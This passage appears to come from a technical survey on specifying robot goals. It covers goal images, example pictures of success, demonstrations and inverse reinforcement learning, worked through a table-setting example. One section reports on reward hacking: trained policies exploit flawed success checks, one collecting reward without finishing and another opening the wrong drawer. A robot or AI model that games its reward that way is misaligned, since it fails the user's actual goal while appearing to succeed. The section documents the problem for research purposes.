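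*Spoofing the Latent State* (2026) reports a measurement that points the other way. It examines LeWM, a world model (a network that predicts the results of actions), in a simulated task where a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. Shifting the block by one pixel changed the embedding about three times as much as shifting the pusher by one pixel. The block is much larger than the pusher, so this result is compatible with weighting by area. In the same task, Sakib and colleagues found that LeWM's distance identified which of two states had the block closer to its goal only 54% of the time. Both results can be true if the pusher usually travels much further than the block.

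*Slot-JEPA* (2026) instead ties the features to separate objects, and its measure followed the robot hand's distance from the goal more closely than point-by-point comparisons did. Separating the objects would still not settle the table example. If each displaced object counted as 1 regardless of size, States 1 and 4 would both score 2, and States 2 and 3 would both score 1.

### Distances that count steps

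A distance can also measure how much remains to be done. *VIP* (2022) trains a network φ on videos so that the value of an image o for a goal image g is

V(o; g) = −‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖.

Any stretch of video can serve as a training example, with its first frame as the start and its last as the goal. Training arranges the embeddings so that V reflects how much time separates the two frames. The method needs no record of the actions, so it can learn from videos of people. *LIV* (2023) explains how V then provides a reward at each moment, based on how much closer the robot has come to the goal.

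Measuring distance in time is better than measuring it in area for many purposes, because a brighter lamp takes no steps to correct. But V counts the steps needed to match the whole photograph, including the parts the user does not care about. Even a perfect V would fail on the table, because the finished tables are no closer to the photograph than the unfinished ones. From State 2 or 3, the robot has to move one object, the fork. From State 1 it has to move the mug and return its arm, and from State 4 it has to move two objects.

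Sakib and colleagues tested a newer distance of this kind, TEMPO, on six simulated tasks involving objects. The planner predicted outcomes with the simulator itself, which ruled out prediction errors. It still completed none of the tasks, because the distance mostly reflected the arm's travel time. A different learned score raised average success to 68%. That score measured the distance from hand to object before contact and from object to target afterwards, so its designers had already decided what mattered.

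### Robots that steer towards a picture

Embedding distances are now a common way to control robots with goal images. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) introduced a video model from Meta and a planner based on it, V-JEPA 2-AC. After training on about 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm, the planner predicts the embedding that would follow from a sequence of actions. It chooses the actions a that minimise

E(a) = ‖P(a; s, z) − z_g‖₁,

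where P is the prediction, s the position of the robot's hand, z the embedding of the current image and z_g that of the goal image. The planner samples many candidate sequences, draws new ones close to the best, and repeats this several times. The robot then carries out the first action, takes a new image and plans again.

The researchers tested the planner in two laboratories absent from its training data, with ten trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a policy that learned from recorded demonstrations and also accepts goal images.

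| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup / a box | 65% / 25% | 15% / 0% |
| Move while holding a cup / a box | 75% / 75% | 15% / 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup / a box | 80% / 65% | 15% / 10% |

A picture of the finished scene was not enough for picking up and placing an object, so the researchers added a picture of the gripper holding the object and another of the object near its destination. The planner pursued the first picture for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the finished scene for 4. It followed this fixed schedule without checking whether it had achieved one picture before moving to the next.

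Intermediate pictures also make the bias towards the arm useful. If the picture shows the gripper closed around the object, matching the arm's position achieves most of what the picture shows. In Sakib and colleagues' simulations, a planner that aimed at the final image failed in all 72 attempts involving objects. When they replaced that image with the frame 20 steps ahead in a recording of the same task, the planner succeeded in 65. They treat this result as an upper bound, because the recording exists only if someone has already done the task.

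*V-JEPA 2* lists further limits. The planner is sensitive to the camera's position, and the researchers tried several by hand before finding one that worked. Prediction errors accumulate over long plans. The method also requires a goal image, although people may find it more natural to describe the goal in words.

Its successor, introduced in *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026), represents local detail better. Even so, *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) finds that such models, including V-JEPA 2.1, can guide planning only when the target lies close to the end of the imagined movement. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) traces a similar problem in LeWM to the distance itself, which reflects true nearness only in a small neighbourhood of the goal. Further away, the distance has false low points that trap the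 planner. This limitation is less serious for a success check than for a planner, because a check needs to be right only about states near its threshold, as long as the false low points stay above that threshold.

A goal image does not show the steps that lead to the result, but practice on the robot can make up for some of this missing guidance. *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026) tested planners on a real arm with six tasks and goals given as images. V-JEPA 2-AC completed 24 of 120 trials. The new planner completed 26 before practising and 64 afterwards. In one task the cube was inside a closed drawer, and in another a cup blocked the drawer, so the robot had to work out that it must first open the drawer or move the cup.

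Hu and colleagues changed the measure instead. Their planner, S-JEPA, adds noise to the goal's embedding and uses a network to restore it, given the actions under consideration. If the network restores the goal accurately, those actions are likely to lead there. At the highest noise level, the goal is completely hidden, and the restoration error becomes the ordinary distance between the predicted scene and the goal. Lower noise levels help when the same actions could have several outcomes. In a simulated room with two doors, one of them blocked at random, the planner reached the goal in 86% of attempts, compared with 42% when the same network used the ordinary distance.

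On a real arm, S-JEPA completed 85 of 100 trials from goal images, while a planner using the ordinary distance completed 60. S-JEPA's measure handles uncertainty better, but it still takes the whole picture as the goal. S-JEPA completed 94 of 100 trials when it received typed instructions. It also did better with text in simulation, which Hu and colleagues attribute to details in the picture that the planner cannot act on in the time it looks ahead.

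### Deciding when the match is good enough

A planner only has to find the best available action, but a success check has to decide when to stop. S-JEPA decides this by scoring the option of doing nothing and stopping the robot when that score no longer falls. This tests whether the robot is still getting closer to the goal, not whether the result is within the user's tolerance.

Hu and colleagues report that the stop signal agreed with a human judge in 87 of 100 trials with goal images and 92 of 100 with text. The robot completed 85 and 94 of those trials, so if the judge only decided whether each trial had succeeded, a signal that always indicated success would have agreed about as often. The signal did pass a harder test, in which the object in the goal image was missing from the scene. In all ten trials, the score stayed above the stopping level and the arm did not move.

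The score is also too coarse to judge the fork's placement. In simulation, it averaged 0.25 when the robot's hand was within 3 cm of its goal position, 0.29 at 3 to 6 cm, and 0.51 beyond 25 cm. These distances also measure the position of the hand, and the user does not care where the hand is.

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, trained a vision-language model to compare the current views of a scene with views of the start and the goal. It estimates progress Φ on a scale from 0 to 1. One of its three estimates works backwards from the goal:

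Φ_B = 1 + H(goal, current),

where H is 0 if the current scene matches the goal and −1 if the robot is back at the start. A scene 20% of the way back has H = −0.2 and Φ_B = 0.8. The other two estimates measure progress from the start and from one moment to the next. The system averages all three and declares the task done at 0.95 or above.

This tolerance of 0.05 has no fixed meaning in centimetres, so no setting of the threshold corresponds to "2 to 6 cm from the rim". The training data come from expert recordings that people divided into stages. Within each stage, progress rises evenly from one sampled frame to the next. A score of 0.95 therefore means the scene resembles the last twentieth of such a recording. If the recording continues while the arm withdraws, the fork may be in place throughout that part. If it ends when the gripper opens, the last twentieth may include frames where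 the robot is still holding the fork.

Tan and colleagues tested the model on 180 real attempts at stacking blocks, folding a T-shirt and clearing a desk, split evenly among successes, partial successes and failures. The model classified 92.8% correctly with several cameras and 83.9% with one. GPT-5 also scored 83.9%, and general models like it often mistook near misses for successes. The backward estimate was not reliable enough by itself. When the researchers trained robots on three real tasks with only that estimate, average success fell from 85.0% to 62.5%.

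Near misses are hard to judge from images because they may differ from successes in only a few pixels. Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, note that an attempt can fail because the gripper is misaligned by 1 mm. They gave models a task description and two images from a simulated kitchen task, and asked which image showed more progress. Gemini 3, a general-purpose model from 2025, chose correctly 54.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A smaller model reached 93.6% after training on successful and failed attempts that began from the same positions.

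### What a camera cannot record

Pictures can also specify too little, for instance about objects that are out of view. Batra and colleagues add that a picture may be unable to show that one object should be inside another. Suppose a user wants a sandwich in a lunchbox and does not care about the tablecloth under it. A photograph of the closed lunchbox fixes the box's position and the tablecloth's colour, but leaves open whether the sandwich is inside.

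Depth can be ambiguous as well. If the overhead camera is 1.5 m above the table, a fork in the middle of the picture looks about 3% larger when it is raised 5 cm, which adds a third of a pixel to a fork ten pixels long. The image hardly shows whether the fork is on the table or hanging above it. Ebert and colleagues therefore used two cameras for tasks that involved lifting an object to a particular point.

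A second camera also helps when the robot blocks the view. With only an outside camera, Hu and colleagues' robot completed 3 of 10 pick-ups, because the gripper hid the object as the fingers closed. It completed 6 with only a wrist camera and 9 with both.

Some features of a scene cannot be seen from any angle. A jar looks the same whether its lid is tight or just resting on the thread, a pan may look the same hot or cold, and a picture does not show weight. A goal image leaves these features open however strict the threshold is. The user can sometimes make them visible by including a kitchen scale or a thermometer in the picture. The goal then depends on a few digits that cover very little of the image, and a whole-image distance would barely change if they were wrong.

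A single picture also omits motion and duration. A photograph of a ball cannot show whether it is rolling or at rest. The instruction "keep moving right" has no final state, so no picture can show it finished, and the definition of a target as a set of final states does not cover it. *RoboJEPA* (2026) includes a task where the robot must lift an object and hold it up until the end of the attempt. The goal image looks the same whether the robot should hold the object for a second or a minute.

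### One picture shows one success

The photograph shows the fork at one distance from the rim. It cannot show the range of distances the user would accept, or that the plate may be anywhere. Likewise, if the user wants any marker in the cup, the photograph specifies a particular one. A robot that tries to match the picture exactly may keep adjusting a scene that is already good enough, as the RT-Sketch experiments showed.

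Cropping a goal image can deliberately leave some features open. Hu and colleagues cropped one so that it showed a cube in a cup without showing which of two cups it was. But cropping removes whole regions of the scene, so it cannot specify that the fork may move as long as it stays close to the plate. Several pictures of different successful scenes can show that kind of variation, if a classifier learns from them which details vary.

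Pictures also take work to produce. *RoboJEPA* made its goal images by running a scripted robot motion and having someone place the object in the gripper by hand. *V-JEPA 2* needed three pictures for each pick-and-place task. Many experiments avoid this work by taking the last frame of an existing recording, which also guarantees that the robot can reach the pictured scene. A person at home has no such recording, and to photograph the fork in the right place, they must first put it there, which completes the robot's task. The effort is worthwhile if the robot will repeat the task, and unnecessary if the user already has a picture of the room from before it became untidy or can generate one from a description.

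## Learning from several pictures of success which details may vary

Suppose the user moves the plate, lays the fork beside it again and takes another photograph. The original photograph alone could not show whether the plate had to stay where it was. Because the user accepts both scenes, any detail that differs between them, such as the plate's position, does not have to match the original.

### What a second success rules out

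Six features describe the scene: the fork's relation to the plate (its side and distance), the fork's angle, the fork's place on the table, the plate's place, the mug's place and the arm's pose. If the goal can fix any subset of these at their values in the photograph and leave the rest open, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible goals, and the photograph is consistent with all of them.

Another success rules out every subset that includes a feature whose value has changed. The mug and arm differ in State 1, and the plate and fork have moved together in State 4:

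| Pictures of success | Features the goal could still fix | Possible goals |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | All six | 64 |
| Photograph and State 1 | Fork's relation to plate, fork's angle, fork's place, plate's place | 16 |
| Photograph, State 1 and State 4 | Fork's relation to plate, fork's angle | 4 |

A single extra picture that differed from the photograph in all four eliminated features would have cut the possibilities from 64 to 4.

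The remaining goals fix the relation, the angle, both or neither. The goal that fixes neither accepts any scene, so no success can rule it out. State 2, a failure, rules it out but leaves the other three, because the fork there is at both the wrong distance and the wrong angle. To show that the angle matters, the user would have to reject a fork that lies in the right place but crosswise.

Elimination also depends on the list of features, because it can keep a relation as a requirement only if the list includes that relation. If the list contained the positions of the fork and plate but not the relation between them, comparing States 1 and 4 would eliminate both positions as requirements, and the check would accept a fork anywhere on the table.

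Several pictures can also show how much a distance may vary. If the fork is 4 cm from the rim in every picture, nothing indicates that 3 cm would be acceptable. Pictures at 2.5 cm and 5.5 cm show that the user accepts both distances. They also suggest that the distances in between are acceptable, but this assumes that the goal allows a continuous range. Some goals don't, as when a book may go in either of two slots on a shelf but not between them.

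### How similar examples make the accepted set too narrow

Elimination treats all the surviving goals alike. A learner can go further if it assumes that the examples are random draws from the acceptable set. If a hypothesis h about that set contains |h| equally likely states, then n independent examples have the probability

p(examples | h) = 1/|h|ⁿ if all of them lie in h, and 0 otherwise.

The weight of h relative to its rivals is this value times the probability that the learner gave h beforehand. Each example that fits both a narrow hypothesis and a wide one raises the weight of the narrow one relative to the wide one. Psychologists who study how people learn concepts from a few examples call this the size principle.

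Several pictures of success can show a learner that a feature matters without any pictures of failure. If a fork's possible angles are divided into 12 ranges of 30 degrees and the user accepts only one, a goal that fixes both the relation and the angle contains a twelfth as many states as one that fixes only the relation. If the two goals start out equally likely, the odds in favour of the narrower one are 12 to 1 after one picture and 144 to 1 after two, because forks would rarely point the same way by chance.

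The same inference misleads when the examples are too similar. Suppose the mug could stand in any of ten places, and the user takes five photographs without touching it. The odds that the mug's place matters rise to 100,000 (10⁵) to 1, and the check will reject State 1. But the pictures were not random draws, because the user had no reason to move the mug. More pictures with the mug in the same place would not correct the error, but a single picture with it elsewhere would rule out the hypothesis that its place matters.

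A few examples give too small a tolerance even when they are drawn at random. Suppose acceptable fork positions are uniformly distributed between 2 and 6 cm from the rim, and the check accepts only positions within the range of the examples. On average, n examples cover 4(n − 1)/(n + 1) cm, and the check rejects a new acceptable fork with probability 2/(n + 1).

| Examples | Average range covered | Acceptable forks rejected |
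|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 cm | 67% |
| 5 | 2.7 cm | 33% |
| 20 | 3.6 cm | 10% |
| 80 | 3.9 cm | 2% |

With five examples and the same rule for the angle, the check would reject 56% of acceptable placements, provided distance and angle vary independently.

A learner that weighs hypotheses by size is less rigid than this, because it keeps some belief in ranges wider than the one it has seen. How much belief it keeps depends on the spread of the examples. Forks at 3.8, 4.0 and 4.2 cm are 1,000 times less likely under the full range of 2 to 6 cm than under the range from 3.8 to 4.2 cm. Forks at 2.5, 4.0 and 5.5 cm are only 2.4 times less likely under the full range than under the narrowest range that fits them.

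### Learning from earlier tasks what tends to matter

Five pictures of success are too few for a learner to tell which shared details are coincidences, such as a mug that is in the same place in each one, so it needs other information to ignore them. *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (Xie, Singh and colleagues, 2018) used other tasks to train a classifier, a network that outputs the probability that an image shows success, to infer a new goal from five successful scenes. In one example, the goal is to have a fork to the right of a plate.

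They photographed pairs of objects in many arrangements and labelled the images for 122 tasks, such as having one object to the left of the other. Each task had about 25 successes and 45 failures. The arm was in a random position in every image, and about a third of the images also contained unrelated objects. For each task, the network with parameters θ takes a small step that makes it more confident about five successes:

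θ′ = θ − α ∇ Σ L(1, f(o; θ)),

where o is one of the five images, f the network's output, L its error and α the size of the step. Training then changes the starting point θ so that the adjusted network, with parameters θ′, correctly classifies other successes and failures of the same task. Failures enter only at this stage. For a new goal, the user supplies five successes and the network takes the small step.

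The arm's position did not help predict the label in any of the tasks, so training favoured a starting point that ignores it. The user therefore does not need to vary the arm's position in the five pictures. But the classifier would probably ignore the arm even if the user wanted it out of the diner's way.

Xie and colleagues tested the classifier on a real arm with 20 tasks and unfamiliar objects. Planning with it succeeded far more often than planning with pixel distance or the distance between embeddings from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild images. Planners that used those distances mostly matched the arm's position, as Ebert and colleagues' robot had. The classifier failed most often when there were unfamiliar extra objects on the table.

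For simulated navigation, researchers trained a separate classifier on 100 tasks in which an agent had to approach a particular object. The agent succeeded in 77.8% of 45 trials with the classifier, 33.0% with pixel distance and 44.0% with autoencoder distance. All three methods had the same five pictures, but the two distance measures compared the scene only with the nearest picture. Having several examples therefore isn't enough if a method accepts only scenes close to one of them and never infers what may change between them.

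Pixel distance did better in one setting, clean simulated images of a rope against a fixed background. Xie and colleagues found it a reasonably good guide to the rope's shape there, though its median error was 0.54, compared with 0.27 for the classifier. To train the rope classifier, they had moved each successful rope around the table, changed its colour and slightly disturbed its shape. This left the rope's place and colour open, while the tolerance for shape depended on how much the researchers had disturbed it. Five nearly identical pictures from a user might not have changed that tolerance.

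### Why a learning robot finds the check's mistakes

In most of the rope tasks where the robot did poorly, it still earned a high score because it had found shapes that the classifier wrongly accepted.

In reinforcement learning, a robot tries actions and repeats those that score well, so a success check that sometimes accepts failures can teach the robot to fail. Suppose a check wrongly accepts one failure in 1,000, and an untrained robot succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. Over 10,000 attempts, the robot gets about ten rewards for failures and one for a success, so it mostly learns to repeat the failures. The check is right on 99.9% of the early attempts, but its accuracy falls as the robot repeats the failures it accepts. Wrongly rejecting successes also slows learning, but it doesn't reward the robot for failing.

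Vision-language models are just as vulnerable to this. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-VL-8B to judge whether a simulated robot had put a nut on a peg. On clips from three demonstrations, the model judged the task complete in 5.3% of the unfinished clips and only 0.6% of the finished ones. A policy trained on the model's judgments collected more and more reward but never completed the task.

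The problem can exist even when the success rate is rising. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of several. Its score came either from Robometer, a model trained to judge robot videos, or from the simulator's test of whether the middle drawer was open.

| | Success | Wrong drawer opened instead |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% |
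| Change after training on Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| Change after training on the simulator's test | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

On a real arm, the policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 10.0% for those trained on the simulator's test.

Luo and colleagues explain which mistakes become more common during training. If training rewards high scores but penalises departures from the initial policy, the best new policy multiplies the frequency of each attempt by a factor that rises exponentially with the attempt's score. An outcome therefore becomes more common if it scores above the attempts it can replace. Most early failures hardly moved anything and scored low, so opening the wrong drawer scored well by comparison. Robometer ranked a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a wrong-drawer failure only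 54% of the time. State 2 could pose the same danger with the fork, because it looks like progress compared with an attempt that never touches the fork.

Their fix makes the check ignore changes to objects that the instruction did not name. They re-rendered the images with those objects back in their starting places and scored the new images instead. Success then rose by 14.1 points, while wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9.

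### Asking about the states the check rates highest

An older remedy is to keep retraining the classifier as the robot learns. In *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (VICE), Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) retrained it after each round, using the user's examples as successes and whatever the current policy did as failures. If the robot reaches a state that the classifier wrongly scores as a success, the next retraining includes that state as a failure and lowers its score.

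This brings back the problem that Bahdanau and colleagues had in their grid world, because an improving robot's real successes also count as failures. VICE allows for it through the form of the classifier:

D(s, a) = p(s, a) / (p(s, a) + π(a | s)).

D is the probability that state s and action a came from the user's examples, π is the policy's probability of choosing a in s, and p is learned and supplies the reward. When the robot's behaviour matches the examples, D settles at one half, so p must equal π rather than fall to zero.

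Examples of successful end states also don't specify when the scene has to match them. In Fu and colleagues' method, the designer chooses whether the robot should be in a successful state at least once, at a particular time or at every step.

Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) report in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* that VICE usually needed around 50,000 success images. They reduced this to 80 per task by having the robot, at regular intervals, show the user the image that the classifier had rated highest since the last question and ask whether it was a success.

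A more familiar strategy is to ask the user about the images the classifier is least sure of. Singh and colleagues found that this worked less well, because it aims for accuracy everywhere, including places the robot has no reason to go. The robot heads for states the classifier rates highly, so the harmful wrong acceptances are among those states. If the robot asks about one of them and the user says no, the answer corrects an error that could have misled the robot. If the user says yes, the robot gains a new example of success, which may differ from the original pictures and so free another feature, as State 1 frees the mug.

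The experiment compared four methods on a real arm, with ten trials for each result. The "fixed classifier" was trained on labelled images before the robot started and was not updated afterwards.

| Task | Questions | Fixed classifier | Questions only | VICE only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
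| Put a book in an empty slot | 75 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

Training took between 90 minutes and four hours, and the questions covered less than half a percent of the robot's steps. The shelf had more than one free slot, and the 80 pictures showed books in different ones. The robot usually chose the slot nearest to where it started, whereas a single goal image would have sent it to the same slot every time.

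These questions do little to correct wrong rejections, because the user never sees an acceptable arrangement that the classifier rates too low to reach the top of the list. The initial pictures therefore still have to cover the variety of arrangements the user wants the classifier to accept.

### Example pictures in a prompt

Many newer checks, such as RoboJev by Chen and TOPReward by Chen and colleagues, use vision-language models and need no example pictures of the particular task. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested such models on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources and found that they tend to err in the dangerous direction, towards "success", when the evidence is ambiguous. On assembly tasks that depend on contact between parts, no model exceeded 60% balanced accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

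A designer can put example images in the prompt. In *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5 to judge 20 images of a robot turning a simulated faucet. It was right 42% of the time with only a description of the task, and every time when they added one image from before the task and one of the finished task.

In all 20 images, the arm's pose was close to that in the success image. On another 20, where the arm was elsewhere, the model accepted only 2 of the 10 successes and rejected 8 of the 10 failures. It apparently treated the arm as part of the goal, as a pixel comparison would. The test is small, and the faucet prompt, unlike most of the others, had no instruction to ignore the arm.

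Xie and colleagues would have removed this dependence by varying the arm, whereas Liu and colleagues avoid it by choosing which frames the reward model receives. They adapt a video generator with three to five recordings of the task, and it produces a success image for each starting scene. Their system then selects the frame of the attempt that most resembles the generated successes, and skips the attempt if no frame is similar enough. Robots trained this way outperformed those trained with five other reward models on all 12 simulated tasks. But a robot that completed the task with its arm in an unusual pose might earn no success reward, because the reward model would never receive an image of the result.

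Gumbsch and colleagues turn the examples into words instead. They cut three demonstrations into clips, each labelled finished or unfinished. One model judges the clips using the instruction, and another rewrites the instruction after seeing some of the mistakes. The system keeps a new version if it raises

share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of finished clips accepted.

A check that rejects everything scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, so the formula strongly favours strictness. The results on the same clips reflect this:

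| Task | Unfinished clips accepted, before and after | Finished clips accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place a can | 26.1%, 0% | 100%, 68.8% |
| Put a square nut on a peg | 1.4%, 0% | 33.3%, 6.7% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0%, 0% | 0%, 41.3% |

Robots learned the can and square-nut tasks better with the rewritten instructions, even though the check missed more of their successes. This is consistent with the idea that missed successes only slow a robot's learning and so do less harm than errors it can exploit.

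Some of the rewritten instructions also require details that were only coincidences in the demonstrations. The original coffee task was to push a mug under a coffee machine. The new version sensibly has the model ignore the arm, but it also requires a small green dot to be visible near the spout. One rewritten instruction for closing a box with its lid requires the closed box to be visibly off the table. The three demonstrations were too similar to show that these details could vary. Because the conditions are in plain words, a person can find the line about the dot and delete it, which would be much harder if the condition were hidden in a classifier's parameters.

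## What a demonstration shows about the goal and which features it leaves unclear

Suppose the user guides the robot's arm through the task once and records it. The recording starts with the fork crosswise on the right of the plate and ends with the scene in the photograph, so its last frame is the same goal image as before. The rest of the recording shows how the scene began, what the user did to it and when they stopped.

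### What the earlier frames add

Earlier frames of a demonstration can show what the last frame hides, such as a sandwich being put in a lunchbox before the lunchbox is closed. They can also show a hand turning the lid of a jar, but not how tight the lid is.

The starting state gives a different kind of evidence, because someone who already had the result they wanted would have had no reason to act. The goal therefore presumably did not hold at the start. In the example with six features, the plate and the mug did not move during the demonstration, so a goal that fixed only the plate's place, only the mug's place, only those two places or nothing at all would already have held at the start. Ruling out these four goals leaves 60 of the possible 64. Pictures of successful outcomes could never rule out one of the four, the goal that fixes nothing.

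The other 60 goals disagree about all four final states:

| State | Goals that accept it, out of 60 | User's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | Done |
| 2 | 4 | Not done |
| 3 | 4 | Not done |
| 4 | 14 | Done |

Four goals accept States 2 and 3 because the arm moved too, and reaching its final pose could have been the entire goal. The doubt about State 4 is more realistic, since the user may have wanted the fork beside the plate or at that particular spot on the table. The recording fits both because the plate never moved.

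A second demonstration can narrow the possible goals. The user moves the plate, mug and arm to new places, then lays the fork beside the plate again. This leaves the same three possible goals as the three pictures of success and one of failure: the fork's relation to the plate, its angle, or both. Each goal classifies the four states correctly.

A user with photographs would have to label another failure to choose between the three, but a user giving demonstrations can distinguish them by choosing the starting state. If the fork starts in the right place but crosswise, and the user only turns it, the angle must be part of the goal. If the fork starts at the right angle but on the wrong side in another demonstration, and the user moves it across, the relation must be part of the goal too. Starting states can also show tolerances. A user who moves the fork from 7 cm to 5 cm and changes nothing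 else has shown that 7 cm is too far.

### Careless demonstrators and late endings

These deductions assume a competent demonstrator who acts only when the goal does not yet hold and stops when it does. If the user is careless in the second demonstration and leaves the fork 25 cm from the plate and crosswise, the two final frames share none of the six features. The only goal that fits both frames is then the one that fixes none of the features, and the starting state has already ruled it out. No possible goal is left, so the learner can at least tell that something went wrong.

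A smaller mistake can cause more harm. If the user puts the fork at the right distance but leaves it crosswise, the one goal that remains specifies only the relation. The resulting check accepts crosswise forks, and the mistake can't be detected from the data. Needless corrections cause the opposite error, because a user who moves the fork from 5 cm to 4 cm out of habit seems to show that 5 cm is unacceptable.

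It is safer to assume only that the goal holds in the recording's last frame, since it may have been met earlier. After releasing the fork, the user moves the arm away, so the fork, plate and mug reach their final positions before the arm does. If we assumed that the recording ended the instant the goal was met, the goal would have to include the arm's final pose. That would leave 32 possible goals, and State 1 would satisfy none of them.

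### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

The general form of this problem comes from reinforcement learning. A reward function R(s, a, s′) gives a number to each step in which action a takes the scene from state s to state s′. A policy is optimal if it has the highest expected total reward, where a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much less later rewards count.

In inverse reinforcement learning, as *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes it, the learner gets an environment and a policy, or recordings of that policy in action, and has to find a reward function for which the policy is optimal. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised all the reward functions that meet this condition and found a great many, a problem they called degeneracy.

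The simplest reward function that fits a demonstration is zero everywhere. Every policy then earns the same total, so whatever the demonstrator did was optimal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that no single experiment can exclude a constant reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the ambiguity remains even with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

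In the table example, the goal that fixes nothing corresponds to zero reward everywhere. Setting the table is then just as good as sitting still, so an optimal demonstrator may do either. We excluded that goal by making a stronger assumption than optimality, that the user would not act without a reason.

Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from the alternatives. Another approach assumes that the demonstrator makes mistakes, but makes costly ones less often:

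p(a | s) ∝ exp(β A(s, a)).

Here A(s, a) is zero for the best action and negative for worse ones, and β measures how reliably the demonstrator avoids bad actions. Under zero reward, A is zero for every action, so the demonstrator would move at random. If the arm could move in ten directions at each of 20 steps, random movement would produce the user's exact path once in 10²⁰ attempts on average, so a purposeful demonstration is overwhelming evidence against zero reward.

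### Which ambiguities change the accepted set

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which changes to a reward leave each kind of data unchanged. It treats an ambiguity as harmless for a given purpose if every reward that fits the data leads to the same answer. Most kinds of data pass this test when the purpose is to make a robot behave optimally in the environment where it learned, but judging final states requires knowing the reward more precisely.

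Suppose a check accepts a state if the reward for reaching it is at least 0.5. Doubling every reward doesn't change the best behaviour, and the check still accepts the same states if the designer also doubles the threshold.

Potential shaping also preserves the best behaviour. It assigns a number Φ to each state, with zero for states that end the task, and changes the reward to

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

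Let the original reward be 1 for laying the fork in place and 0 for everything else. Let γ = 0.9, and let Φ be 0.8 when the fork is in the gripper and 0 otherwise.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up the fork | 0 | 0.72 |
| Lay it in place | 1 | 0.20 |
| Total, counting the later step at 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

A robot does equally well under both rewards because the totals match. But a check for a reward of 0.5 now accepts a fork in the gripper and rejects a finished table. A check that used the total for the complete run would avoid this error. It would also reject a run in which the robot held the fork forever, since the shaped reward subtracts 0.08 at each further step and the total falls back to zero.

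A different ambiguity arises when an action's result is uncertain. Suppose that when the gripper opens, the fork stays straight nine times out of ten and rolls crosswise the tenth, and the run then ends. A reward of 1 for straight and 0 for crosswise averages 0.9, and so does a reward of 0.9 for both. The two rewards lead to the same behaviour, but under the second, the check accepts a crosswise fork.

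On a slippery table where the fork rolls half the time, the averages would be 0.5 and 0.9, and the rewards could lead to different behaviour. Skalse and colleagues prove a much stronger version of this. If an action's outcome probabilities change in the new environment, then for any average you choose, some reward fits the original behaviour perfectly and gives the action that average. The proof relies on rewards that depend on an action's outcome, which is what a success check has to measure.

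Demonstrations provide the least evidence about states the demonstrator never reached. In the first recording, the user never moved the plate, so State 4 did not occur. Suppose laying the fork beside the plate takes 10 seconds, moving the plate as well takes 20, and γ is 0.99 per second. Success is then worth 0.90 after 10 seconds and 0.82 after 20. The user would take the shorter option whether or not State 4 counted as a success, so the recording provides no evidence either way. Skalse and colleagues show that the reward in unvisited states can take almost any value. The main limit is that it must not be so high that the demonstrator should have gone there instead.

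They also suggest combining demonstrations from several environments, which has the same effect as moving the plate before the second demonstration. Their results describe what a learner could recover with unlimited data and the right model of the demonstrator. Real recordings are few and people rarely act optimally, so a practical learner will usually recover less.

### Whether the route was part of the goal

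The set of acceptable final states doesn't specify the route, but people sometimes care about it. A full cup should stay upright on its way to the table, and a knife should not pass close to a diner's face. Checking such requirements means evaluating the whole run instead of the final state. When the user lifts the fork over the plate, the learner has to work out whether the user wants that route or was just getting the fork to the other side.

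Roboticists have studied which aspects of a demonstration a robot should imitate. Alissandrakis, Otero and Saunders combined a formal treatment of this problem with user studies of how people naturally demonstrate tasks. Calinon and Billard (2007) point out that following the path of the hand is enough to copy someone writing letters on a board, but someone learning tennis should also pay attention to the arm. They wanted to find a representation that keeps the key aspects of a gesture and discards the variation between people.

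Demonstrations help rule out features that vary while the result stays the same. If five people write the same letter with their elbows in different positions, the position of the elbow does not matter. It is less safe to conclude that a feature matters because it appears in every demonstration. If five people all lift a fork over a plate, they may have done so only because it was the shortest way.

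A demonstrated route is stronger evidence about the goal when the user passed up an easier one. Suppose the user moves the fork around the plate although the way across is clear. Someone who cared only about the final state might do this one time in 20, whereas someone who wanted to keep the fork from passing over the plate would do it nearly every time. The detour therefore multiplies the odds that the user wanted to avoid the plate by about 20. If a tall vase had blocked the way across, both kinds of user would have made the detour, so it would leave the odds unchanged.

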